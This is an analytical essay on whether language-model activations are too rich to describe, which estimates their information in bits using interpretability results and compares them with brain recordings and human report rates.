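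When the category changed, the old words quickly dropped out of the top of the ranking. After eight animals, a single colour was enough to fill the top with colours.

Two tasks can also compete for space. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two things. When these were two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, both were present at the same token about as often as chance would predict. When one was a concept and the other an arithmetic problem, a token that held one also held the other only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired tokens from different prompts.

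Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, argue that the figure of 25 concepts may be artificially high, because a method based on output tokens picks up several words for the same thing. They helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory and exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic before the paper came out. They think the content of the J-space may be closer to a single "state of mind" than to dozens of independent items. The word-list results support at least their claim about redundancy.

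### Counting the bits

The formula for feature combinations also applies here. If 25 of 100,000 tokens are active and every combination is equally likely, specifying which ones takes

$$\log_2\binom{100{,}000}{25} \approx 330 \text{ bits}.$$

If the model can distinguish eight levels of strength for each active feature, the total rises from 330 to about 405 bits. The estimate for 64 active features out of a million was 980 bits without strengths, about three times the 330 bits here.

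A list of the 25 tokens would convey all 330 bits. An ordered list of 25 arbitrary tokens can carry 415 bits, and the order accounts for about 84 of them. A report could use the order to rank the concepts by strength.

Even 330 bits is probably an overestimate for one activation, because related words become active together. If all 25 words belonged to one of 1,000 categories, and the category determined which words were active, specifying them would take only 10 bits. Specifying six unrelated words out of 100,000 takes about 90 bits, while one word takes about 17 and two take about 32. These smaller figures don't include any concepts other than the words on the list, such as the fact that the text is a list.

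### Blended words and attractors

According to Ji and colleagues, information disappears when many trajectories settle into the same attractor. Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment that looks for something similar in a language model. They took 16 pairs of country names and put a blend of the two starting vectors into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

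With $\alpha = 0$ the model receives country B, and with $\alpha = 1$ it receives country A. Values in between give it a mixture that no actual token produces. They varied $\alpha$ in 40 sentences per pair and recorded the activation at that position in every layer. To see which country each activation resembled, they measured where it fell on the line from the activation for pure B to the activation for pure A.

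In the early layers, this position moved smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one end or the other and switched sharply at a threshold value of $\alpha$. The workspace band begins at the same depth. Because this measurement doesn't use the lens, it gives some independent evidence that the boundary is real.

For the most evenly balanced mixtures, most activations in the early layers were near the middle of the line. About halfway through the layers, the J-space component had settled on one country in most trials, while the rest of the activation was often still in between. In later layers, both had settled.

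The loss would be considerable if the model had to report the mixture. Suppose $\alpha$ takes one of 1,024 equally likely values, and so carries 10 bits. Once the activation lies at one end of the line, knowing which end gives at most 1 bit about $\alpha$.

The resemblance to attractors is only partial. An attractor network applies the same dynamics repeatedly until it settles, whereas an activation passes once through a fixed number of layers, each with different weights. The measurement also covers only one line through activation space, so other directions may still record the mixture. Most importantly, ordinary text never contains a blend of two tokens. "France" starts at one end of the line and stays there, so the sharp switch discards nothing that was in the text. The experiment shows that the model can turn graded inputs into discrete alternatives, but not that it loses bits this way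 in normal use.

Dehaene and Naccache had proposed graded stimuli as a test of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace that marks conscious access in the brain. In their commentary, they still list ignition as not yet fully demonstrated. They acknowledge the blended-word result, which came after their first draft, and interpret it and the arithmetic test together as evidence of a system with limited capacity. They add that its limits may not resemble those of the human workspace, where working memory typically holds three or four items.

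### What the lens may miss

Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures the model's workspace only approximately. One reason is that it has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two words and "blackmail" appears as "black". Some concepts may have no close equivalent among the tokens. In another set of experiments, swapping the directions for countries changed the answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words at normal strength never worked. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them doesn't match the directions for the corresponding words.

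The researchers tried to remove this limitation by training a model to propose short phrases whose directions reconstruct an activation. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 10% for single tokens, because the researchers first rescaled the activations to even out the variance across directions. It still suggests that more of an activation may be nameable than the J-space includes. A larger vocabulary would not change the bit count very much. Specifying 25 active phrases out of a million takes about 415 bits instead of 330.

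The lens also treats the active concepts as an unordered collection. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, though the model may well represent this. Such relations would add information. For example, recording how 24 active concepts pair up would take about 38 bits.

Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or real content. They are also unsure why the lens finds so little in the first third of the layers. Early layers may not yet contain anything the model could report, or they may encode it in a way that an average over all later layers can't detect.

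The comparison between the J-space component and the remainder is also limited because both came from vectors for concepts that already have names, and the test was whether the model would say one name instead of another. The 5% therefore shows that the remainder has little influence on which named concept the model reports, but not what would happen if someone asked the model to describe whatever the remainder contains.

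Anthropic hasn't released the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so outside researchers can't check the capacity figures directly. Anthropic has published code for the lens, and Neuronpedia hosts readouts for open models. The Hugging Face article applied the lens to Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24, and body parts such as "legs" and "claws" followed at layer 25. The logit lens didn't produce "spider" until after layer 26. This result reproduces the readout for one prompt, but it doesn't test the capacity figures or the exchanges.

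*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, also describes a broader replication. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Small and nameable, or large and unreported

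These results are a problem for the argument that language models have states too rich to describe, whether "the state" means the J-space component or the whole activation.

If "the state" means the J-space component, reports do draw on it, but it isn't very rich. By the count above, it holds at most a few hundred bits, and probably far fewer. Each active direction also comes with a token, so a list of 25 tokens would convey most of the content. This part was bound to be nameable because the lens only looks for directions tied to words, but it could have been larger or had less control over reports.

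If the state is the whole activation, it may be much richer, but most of it has little effect on reports. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Not counting features that mainly promote the next token, at most about 15% were closely aligned with the J-space. The features outside it were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. A state that reports don't draw on fails the third requirement of Ji and colleagues' account, as the state of a person's liver cells does.

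A defender could reply that leaving information out is what ineffability is. On this view, the whole activation corresponds to the trajectory and the J-space component to the attractor. The remainder affects reports only through the J-space, just as the trajectory affects speech only through the attractor. This is the best reply available, and the experiments with fixed J-space coordinates fit it well. But in Ji and colleagues' account, the trajectory is the path that working memory takes towards the attractor, so the two concern the same content. Much of the remainder, by contrast, seems to be processing of a kind that global workspace theorists regard as unconscious even in people, like the processing that keeps us balanced, which people don't find ineffable.

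Information in the rest of the state can also become available for reports. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with line breaks at a regular width. When it continued a passage, it broke the line at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When they asked how long a line was, number words appeared in the J-space, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". The model was already using the count, and the question brought it into the part of the state that reports draw on.

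The line length resembles the letters in Sperling's grid. Most of the model's reports omit it, but the model can report it when asked, so it isn't ineffable. To support the stronger claim, a defender would need to identify information that influences the model's behaviour but that no question can bring into the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work at Anthropic, which found that when a language model adds two numbers, its account of how it did so has little to do with how it reached the result. The model seems unable to describe this process, although more specific questions might help. But a method of adding two numbers would easily fit into a paragraph, so an excess of information can't explain the failure.

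## How much ineffability the estimates still predict

Estimates of what a single activation holds run from 65,536 bits, its nominal capacity, down to the 150 bits that a 50-token prompt supplies. Since a report can't supply more information about a state than it contains, $I(X;M) \le H(M)$, and the ineffability of the state satisfies

$$H(X|M) \ge H(X) - H(M).$$

The right-hand side is the smallest possible loss. If it is negative, the smallest possible loss is zero.

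The table applies this to reports of 1, 20 and 100 tokens. It assumes 3 bits per token, so the reports carry 3, 60 and 300 bits. The third column lists all the other assumptions.

| State | Bits held | Also assumed | Least loss, 1 token | Least loss, 20 tokens | Least loss, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal width | 65,536 | 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits, every pattern equally likely | 65,533 | 65,476 | 65,236 |
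| Sparse features | 1,170 | 64 active out of a million, 8 levels of strength, every combination equally likely | 1,167 | 1,110 | 870 |
| J-space | 330 | 100,000 words in the vocabulary, every set of 25 equally likely | 327 | 270 | 30 |
| Input bound, 50-token prompt | 150 | None | 147 | 90 | 0 |
| Input bound, 1,000-token prompt | 3,000 | None | 2,997 | 2,940 | 2,700 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a 100-token report must leave out about 870 bits of the sparse features and about 30 bits of the J-space, while a 50-token prompt forces no loss. If we instead go by nominal width, almost everything is lost whatever the model writes.

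However, the inequality requires the actual entropy of the state, which the first three rows don't give. The nominal width is only an upper bound, and the other two counts are too high for the part of the activation that they describe, so subtracting 300 from these numbers overstates the loss. Only the last two rows give true minimums for the loss, because different prompts lead to different activations and $H(X)$ then equals the entropy of the text. These minimums still depend on the figure of 3 bits per token.

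The rows also limit one another. After a 50-token prompt the activation holds 150 bits, however many features a dictionary lists. So the 870-bit loss requires an input of at least 390 tokens, and the 30-bit loss requires at least 110. If the prompt fits in the vector and carries information at the same rate as the report, the whole activation loses at least 3 bits for every token by which the prompt is longer than the report.

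The rate for reports could be higher or lower than 3 bits. A list of 100 arbitrary tokens could hold 1,660 bits, more than enough for the sparse features. On the other hand, random sampling uses up part of any report. The exact version of the inequality is

$$H(X|M) = H(X) - H(M) + H(M|X),$$

where the last term is the part of the report that the state doesn't determine. If one in every three bits came from random choices between wordings, a 100-token report could give at most 200 bits about the state. The minimum losses for the sparse features and the J-space would rise to 970 and 130 bits, and for the 50-token prompt it would still be zero.

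### When the minimum is zero

Information can still be lost when the minimum is zero. Suppose someone looks at the lamp, which can be any of eight colours, and writes 100 tokens about the table it stands on. The report carries 300 bits and the colour only 3, so the inequality allows for a perfect report, but the reader learns nothing about the colour. The inequality depends only on the amounts of information, whatever the information is about.

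*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model read the same passage after one of two questions. When asked to predict the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", an adjective, as the sentence required, but no word for "adjective" appeared among the lens's top readouts anywhere in the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. The same happened with verb tense. Specifying one of eight parts of speech takes only 3 bits, so even a short report would have had room for it. As with the length of a line, the model used the property in both cases, but the property's name became available for a report only when the question asked about it.

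A matching test could measure the actual loss. The model would describe its state after each of 1,024 equally likely prompts, and a reader would try to match one description to its prompt, given the full list. If the reader always picks the right prompt, the descriptions convey all 10 bits. If the reader can only ever narrow the list to 32 equally likely candidates, the descriptions convey 5 bits. However, the model could get a perfect score by copying out its prompt.

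### A report that repeats the prompt

An output that copies the model's input is the hardest case for the claim that language models have indescribable states. Anyone with the weights can recompute the activations from the copy, so $H(X|M)$ is zero for them even though the copy doesn't describe the activations.

This much requires only that the network is deterministic. If the map from prompts to activations is also one-to-one, the reverse holds too. A report that lets a reader rebuild the activation must also let them rebuild the prompt, because only one prompt could have produced that activation. So

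$$H(X|M) = 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad H(D|M) = 0.$$

A report that leaves nothing out therefore has to specify the prompt's exact wording and punctuation. Suppose a user's question could be worded in 1,024 equally likely ways. A report that conveys the question's full meaning but not its wording leaves out 10 bits, although few people would call the wording ineffable.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for exceptions among the prompts most likely to produce them. They took the ten prompts whose last activations were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to the end of each, and compared all the results. They compared more than 343 billion pairs in each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, and no two activations coincided. They also ran their recovery algorithm on Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Given the activations at every position of one layer, it recovered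 all 50 ten-token prompts, in about nine minutes each.

A row of activations and the prompt are therefore interchangeable for someone with the weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that researchers can often train a system to recover a model's input from its next-token probabilities alone.

Someone who asks how a coffee tastes could be told to buy certain beans, brew them a certain way, and drink the result. These instructions identify the taste completely if the listener's tongue and brain work like the speaker's, but they don't describe it. Repeating a prompt likewise identifies the activation without describing it, provided that the prompt is run through the same weights.

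### A listener without the weights

Most people who read a model's report don't have its weights. For them, the relevant quantity is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity $K(x|m)$, and a copy of the prompt may barely lower it. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the vectors in language models. A word's number in the vocabulary is arbitrary, so it contains no information about the vector the model learned for that word. Similarly, a reader who sees the word "spider" doesn't learn any of the 4,096 numbers that represent it in the model.

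$K(x|m)$ is at most the vector's 65,536 bits plus a constant. Ji and colleagues similarly argue that, because the complexity is finite, a person's experience can in principle be described even to a listener who knows nothing about the speaker's brain. Sending the weights instead would take about 128 billion bits for a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, so it would save bits only after about two million activations.

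It's hard to establish how far below the ceiling $K(x|m)$ lies. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a paper about measuring information for systems with limited computing power, describes a theorem that explains why. For any given formal system, there is a constant $L$ such that we can't prove within it that any particular string has a complexity above $L$, even though nearly all strings do. On typical machines, $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits. The limit also applies to $K(x|m)$, which can exceed $K(x)$ by at most a constant. So we can argue that a particular activation probably takes 50,000 bits to specify, but we can't prove it.

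The repeated prompt supports Ji and colleagues' preference for the Kolmogorov measure when one individual communicates with another, and suggests that this measure is closer to what people ordinarily mean by indescribable. The copy leaves nothing out as measured by conditional entropy, but a person who reads it learns only which text caused the activation.

But on the Kolmogorov measure, ineffability depends little on richness. Suppose a model only receives the prompts "yes" and "no", equally often. Its activation holds 1 bit, which a one-word report conveys. For a listener without the weights, $K(x|m)$ could still be tens of thousands of bits, because the vector has as many components as any other activation. A state that holds almost no information would then be about as ineffable as the state after reading a novel.

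In Ji and colleagues' account, the term $K(p|\tilde p)$, which measures the difference between speaker and listener, is essentially zero for two copies of one language model, because one copy can put the other into an identical state by sending its prompt. No two people can do this. So the account implies that a model's states may be highly ineffable to its users but perfectly effable to its copies, even though the states contain the same number of bits in both cases.

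Having the weights would not help a person much in practice. Running a model with 8 billion weights over 50 tokens takes roughly 800 billion additions and multiplications, or about 25,000 years at one per second. Kolmogorov complexity does not reflect this computation because it depends only on the length of a program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* raises a similar objection to "sophistication", a related measure meant to separate a string's structure from its randomness. If programs can run without a time limit, many complex objects no longer count as complex. Usable information fits human readers better because it can be defined by what they can work out.

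### What would make a model say that something is missing

People who find an experience ineffable usually say so. A loss of information doesn't by itself produce that remark, and a language model can make it without any loss, because models learn from the many things people have written about the limits of words. When a model writes that something is hard to put into words, this is evidence of a loss only if the model would have written something else had there been no loss.

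Ji and colleagues suggest that, in people, the attractor's estimate of the size of its own basin could signal loss. They think this estimate would plausibly help people judge their own uncertainty and anticipate a listener's.

For a language model to have a comparable signal, three things would have to be true:

1. Some quantity in the network rises and falls with the amount of information that the report leaves out. It would be high if many different states would have led to the same report and low if few would have.
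2. That quantity reaches the part of the state that reports draw on. If the results on the J-space are right, it would probably appear there as words such as "more", "vague" or "roughly".
3. The quantity controls what the model says about omissions. Suppressing it would stop the model from claiming that something is missing, and raising it would produce the claim even after a complete report.

The design of a transformer allows for the first of these. A person's visual impression of briefly seen letters fades within a second or so, but a model's stored keys and values persist. As the model finishes a report, attention can reach both the original text and the report so far, so a later layer could compare the two without an attractor or a basin. Training on next-token prediction may not produce such a comparison, though, because it would reward one only where the next word depends on what someone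 has left unsaid.

Some evidence suggests that judgements about the model's own processing can reach the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that training the model as an assistant added reactions to its own behaviour. "BUT" appeared when the researchers began the model's answer with words that went against its preferences, and "damn" appeared when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. These reactions show that the second condition could be met, though neither is an estimate of lost information.

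Their experiments with injected thoughts show why a claim to have noticed something is weak evidence. In one case, they injected nothing but began the model's answer with a false claim that it had detected a thought. The likeliest next word was "elephant", which had already been active while the model was reading the question, as one of the lens's top words.

A variant of these experiments could test for a signal of loss. Gurnee and colleagues also injected the part of a concept's representation that lies outside the J-space. The model rarely named the concept, even when this part was several times stronger than the J-space part had to be for the model to name it. They scored only whether the model named the concept, so it could still have detected something it couldn't name. A researcher could repeat the injections and ask the model only whether anything is present that it has no word for.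 If it answered yes more often than it did with no injection, or with a random vector of the same size, it would have some sign of content it can't put into words.

### Ineffability in a state with few bits

If a state is ineffable because it is rich, the information lost should shrink as the report gets longer. For a state of 1,170 bits, the minimum loss falls from 870 bits at 100 tokens to 570 at 200, and reaches zero at 390. Explanations based on simplicity or fine grain don't predict this decline, so they would not be refuted even if activations held very little information.

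The first possible source of ineffability is simplicity. Suppose one of a model's million features stands for something that no human language has a word for. Specifying which feature is active takes 20 bits, or about seven tokens of prose. But if the feature has no parts that a listener already knows, the model can't build a description of it, and a report of 1,000 tokens would do no better than one of ten. Jakab explains the ineffability of unique hues in the same way. A researcher could identify the feature by its number in a dictionary of features, but the number would mean something only to people who had the dictionary. If this explanation applies to language models, some features should affect a model's behaviour but never show up in its answers, however many questions someone asks and however long the answers are.

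The minimal phenomenal experiences that Mago and colleagues discuss in people are extremely simple. If such states are hard to describe, it can't be because they have too much content.

An explanation based on fine grain predicts that a model can tell two states apart when it compares them directly but can't identify either one alone. The length of a line of text might be an example. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The model might represent the length only roughly, or the spread might come from the lens, since number words close in value probably have similar directions. To find out, a researcher could show the model lines of 40 and 41 characters and ask which is longer, then show it one of them and ask for its length. If it succeeded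 only at the first task, its reports would resemble those of people who can distinguish turquoise34 from turquoise35 only side by side.

Too much information couldn't explain that failure, because 7 bits are enough to specify any length up to 100, and a single token can carry more than twice as much. Raffman's explanation for people, that memory doesn't keep such fine distinctions, wouldn't directly apply either, because the line is still in the model's input when it answers, and attention can still access the activations that encode its length. The model would have access to the exact length but be unable to convert it into the right number.

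## Whether brains would pass the same test

Most of the evidence so far lowers the estimate of how much information a language model's state holds. Activations seem to have more coordinates than they need, they repeat one another across layers, and only a small part of them has much effect on reports. But the brain may have the same properties. Neurons fire in correlated groups, and most of them play no direct part in speech. If these properties disqualify a language model, they should disqualify a person too, and the argument would then rule out the brain, which was Ji and colleagues' model case of a rich state.

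### The dimension of cortical activity

Neuroscientists treat each neuron they record as a coordinate and count dimensions much as interpretability researchers do. Stringer and colleagues showed awake mice each of 2,800 natural images twice while recording about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex. To exclude noise, they estimated only the variation that recurred on the second viewing. The variance along the $n$th principal direction fell roughly as $1/n$.

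This is a slow decline. If 10,000 directions followed it exactly, the first 75 would account for half of the variance, but reaching 90% would take about 3,760. The participation ratio would be only 58, so the same activity could count as having tens of dimensions or thousands, depending on the measure.

Stringer and colleagues also proved that if the variance fell any more slowly, tiny changes in the image would dominate the activity. The dimension also depended on the input. When the mice saw simpler sets of images, the variance fell faster, much as the estimates for language models were lower for shorter texts.

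Later work partly supports the result. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar decline in macaque monkeys, but it used only 166 neurons, which may be too few to determine the rate of decline. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* reanalysed the mouse responses with estimators designed for noisy data with more neurons than trials. It found that variance declines faster across the later directions than Stringer and colleagues had suggested.

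Larger recordings have not settled how far the dimension grows. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged one million neurons across the mouse cortex. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour, but the total number of dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons.

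Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, reached a different conclusion. They used electrode recordings of 125 to 520 neurons per session, over 26 sessions, from the visual cortex of mice on a treadmill in front of a grey screen. They wrote the participation ratio in terms of the number of neurons $N$:

$$D = \frac{N}{1+v^2+(N-1)(m^2+s^2)}.$$

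Here $v$ measures how unequal the neurons' variances are, $m$ is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, and $s$ is the spread of those covariances, all relative to the average variance. If $v$ is zero and $m^2+s^2$ is 0.0025, 100 neurons have a dimension of about 80, and 10,000 neurons have about 385. The dimension stays below 400 for any number of neurons, because even weak correlations greatly limit the dimension of a large population.

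In the mouse data, the extrapolated dimension had stopped growing by the time the count reached a few thousand neurons. Dahmen and colleagues tested the method on imaging data from the frontal cortex, where predictions from 275 neurons agreed well with direct measurements from up to 10,000 neurons. They attribute the correlations mostly to strong recurrent connections, the loops through which neurons affect one another's later activity. They describe the dimension as low relative to the number of neurons but at least in the hundreds.

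The two studies may not disagree about the activity itself. Dahmen and colleagues point out that a measure weighting each direction by its variance can level off while a count of significant directions keeps growing. If variance falls exactly as $1/n$, going from 10,000 directions to a million raises the participation ratio, which is one such weighted measure, only from 58 to 126.

### Simple tasks and compressible patterns

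Older recordings often gave much lower figures for dimension. In *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?*, the neuroscientist Matthew Perich (2026) says that we should probably expect low dimension from the constrained tasks used in most laboratory experiments. Activity in the motor cortex, for instance, has more dimensions when an animal makes many kinds of movement than when it only reaches from point to point. The multiple-choice questions that Joshi and colleagues gave to language models raise the same problem.

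Low estimates of dimensionality don't always come from recording few neurons. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* analyzed recordings from primate visual cortex with a method that separates variation shared across neurons from variation specific to each one. Tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant shared patterns. This is little evidence about the weaker patterns, which account for most of the dimensions found in the mouse recordings.

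Perich also describes grid cells, which help rats keep track of where they are. In recordings of more than 100 of these neurons, the activity lay mostly in six linear dimensions, and within those it followed the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. The two coordinates on that surface would be enough to work out the rat's position, but another brain area reading the neurons directly might depend on the six-dimensional arrangement.

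Few dimensions needn't mean little information, as an imaging study of people shows. *High-level cognition is supported by information-rich but compressible brain activity patterns* (2024) compared people listening to a story, listening to scrambled versions of it, and resting. It measured how accurately a classifier could decode their brain activity, and how many components the classifier needed to reach a given accuracy. The intact story gave the highest peak accuracy and needed the fewest components, so the patterns with the most decodable information were also the easiest to compress. These accuracy scores reflect only what the classifier was asked to decode. If it had to choose among 300 moments of the story, even a perfect score would demonstrate only about 8 bits of information.

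### The same estimator on both sides

Published estimates of dimensionality for brains and language models are not directly comparable, because the experiments differ in sample size, noise and input. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) removed some of these differences by applying the same corrected participation ratio to both.

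The ordinary ratio is too low when there are few stimuli or few neurons. If activity is spread evenly and at random over $D$ directions, a recording of $Q$ neurons and $P$ stimuli gives approximately

$$\frac{1}{\hat D} \approx \frac{1}{D}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}.$$

With 50 true dimensions, 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, the estimated dimension is about 29. The estimate is too low because some terms in the calculation use the same stimulus or the same neuron twice. Chun and colleagues average only over terms in which no stimulus or neuron repeats, and in simulations this recovered the true dimension of 50.

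They then applied the corrected ratio to recordings from mice, macaques and people viewing natural images, and to Llama 3's activations on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The estimates stayed nearly constant when they removed stimuli or neurons. In Llama, the dimension rose towards the middle layers and then fell, as it does with other measures. But images and translated sentences vary in different ways, so a higher dimension in brains or in language models would not show that either is richer in general.

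Neurons are also noisy, so the same neuron responds differently to two showings of one image, while a language model gives the same activation each time for the same input. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated dimension in simulated data with noise, and that it gave a much higher figure than their own local estimator for recordings from macaque visual cortex. Schulte and Rügamer found that it underestimated dimension in noise-free, high-dimensional data. Without a correction for noise, TwoNN could make a brain look higher-dimensional merely because its neurons are noisy.

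In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) predicted the brain activity of people listening to natural speech from language models' activations on the same words. A small number of directions in the activations supported the prediction. Principal component analysis needed substantially more directions to predict as well, so the directions along which the activations vary most are not the ones that matter most for predicting brain activity. However, the result concerns only what the activations and brain activity have in common, and a listener's brain may hold a great deal that no language model's activations could predict.

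### What people can report

Ineffability depends less on a state's dimension than on the gap between the information in the state and the information in a report. Sperling's experiments are the classic attempt to measure that gap in people. He flashed a grid of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People who tried to name every letter managed four or five. In the partial-report version, a high, middle or low tone after the grid disappeared indicated which row to name, and people named about three of its four letters. They didn't know in advance which row it would be, so about nine of the twelve letters must have been available when the tone sounded. When the tone came about a second after the grid disappeared, the advantage over naming every letter was mostly gone.

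If each letter is one of 21 equally likely consonants, it carries 4.4 bits, so the twelve-letter grid holds 53 bits. About 40 of those were available to viewers, and a full report conveyed about 20. The loss of about 20 bits is real but tiny compared with the number of neurons. Twelve letters fit easily into a sentence, but people fail to report them all because the letters fade faster than they can say them.

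The philosopher Ned Block has taken such results as evidence that people consciously see more than they can report. An opposing view is that the unreported letters are available to the brain but not consciously seen until the tone directs attention to them. Sperling's data don't distinguish between these views, because the only evidence about the letters left uncued on one trial comes from other trials in which the tone cued them.

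Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher argued in 2016 that people see less than they think they do. On their account, the visual system represents a few objects in detail and the rest by summary statistics, such as the average colour or orientation of a group of items. Someone looking at a forest would see more than four trees, but not every leaf. This fits the finding that people often overlook large changes to a scene. If they are right, the impression of a rich scene comes from a state with much less information than the scene, and the feeling that words can't fully describe an experience isn't good evidence of how many bits the words leave out.

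Measured rates of human output are also low. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* summarises an estimate by Zheng and Meister of about 10 bits per second, averaged over activities such as speaking, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 to 6 bits per second for pointing with a computer mouse. Ordinary speech at 150 words a minute, or roughly 3.3 tokens a second, comes to about 10 bits per second at 3 bits per token. Reading out Sperling's 53 bits at this rate would take about five seconds, several times longer than the letters last.

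The figure of 10 bits per second remains contested, partly because it includes only what the experimenter scores. A typist's rate includes the choice of key but not the exact path of each finger, which the brain also has to control. This is a reasonable objection to using the figure as a measure of everything the brain does, but a weaker one to using it as a limit on deliberate reports, which is what matters for ineffability.

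Some limits would remain even if people had more time to speak, as with the two turquoises. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* reports that when people had to say which of a known set of stimuli they had just perceived, their performance averaged around 2.5 bits over many studies, which is equivalent to choosing reliably among about six alternatives.

So the reportable part of a person's state is small too. Visual cortex may relate to a person's reports roughly as the part of an activation outside the J-space relates to a model's reports. What visual cortex represents affects what people say, but most of it seems to reach speech only through working memory. A critic who dismisses the part of a language model's activation outside the J-space because reports don't draw on it directly has to dismiss most of those million neurons for the same reason.

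### What separates them

Low dimension does not distinguish brains from language models. Both have far fewer effective dimensions than units, both appear simpler on simple inputs, and for both the measured dimension depends on the estimator. Brain recordings can't establish a large number of bits either. Telling 2,800 images apart demonstrates at most 11.5 bits, about the same limit as for a sample of a few thousand activations. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* analysed 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from five mice that viewed gratings tilted between 43 and 47 degrees, and found that the information in the population grew without limit with the number of neurons. But the test was whether the tilt was above or below 45 degrees, so the answer carries at most 1 bit. More neurons make that answer more reliable, as extra copies do in the noise formula, but they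 don't raise the 1-bit limit.

The remaining difference between brains and language models is how much information they receive. A deterministic language model can't hold more bits than its text contains, which is 3,000 for a 1,000-token prompt. The eyes take in much more. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone cell, a light receptor in the eye, outputs about 270 bits per second, and that six million cones output about 1.6 billion.

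That is a nominal capacity, like the 65,536 bits of an activation, and it should be reduced in the same way, because neighbouring cones receive nearly the same light and that light changes little from one moment to the next. Even if only one bit in a thousand were new, a second of vision would supply 1.6 million bits, more than 500 times as many as the prompt. The two would be equal only if the cones' signals were more than 500,000-fold redundant.

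This supply, plus noise and traces of the brain's own history, sets a ceiling on how much information a brain state holds, as in Ji and colleagues' bound on working memory. A language model's activations hold exactly as much as the corresponding ceiling allows, at least in theory, because different prompts lead to different activations. No such result exists for brains, and Ji and colleagues' account assumes the opposite. So the brain's entropy could be hundreds of times that of a language model reading a page, or much closer to it, and the recordings don't show which.

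Language models can have this advantage too. A million-token input supplies about 3 million bits, roughly two seconds of vision on the same assumption, though the model would have to spread them over its stored keys and values rather than hold them in one activation. A model that processed video could receive far more.

Another difference between brains and language models is that a language model given Sperling's twelve letters could copy them all out, while a person could not. The letters contain only 53 bits, much less than a page of text, yet the person could not report them all. By this measure, the person's state is harder to put into words.
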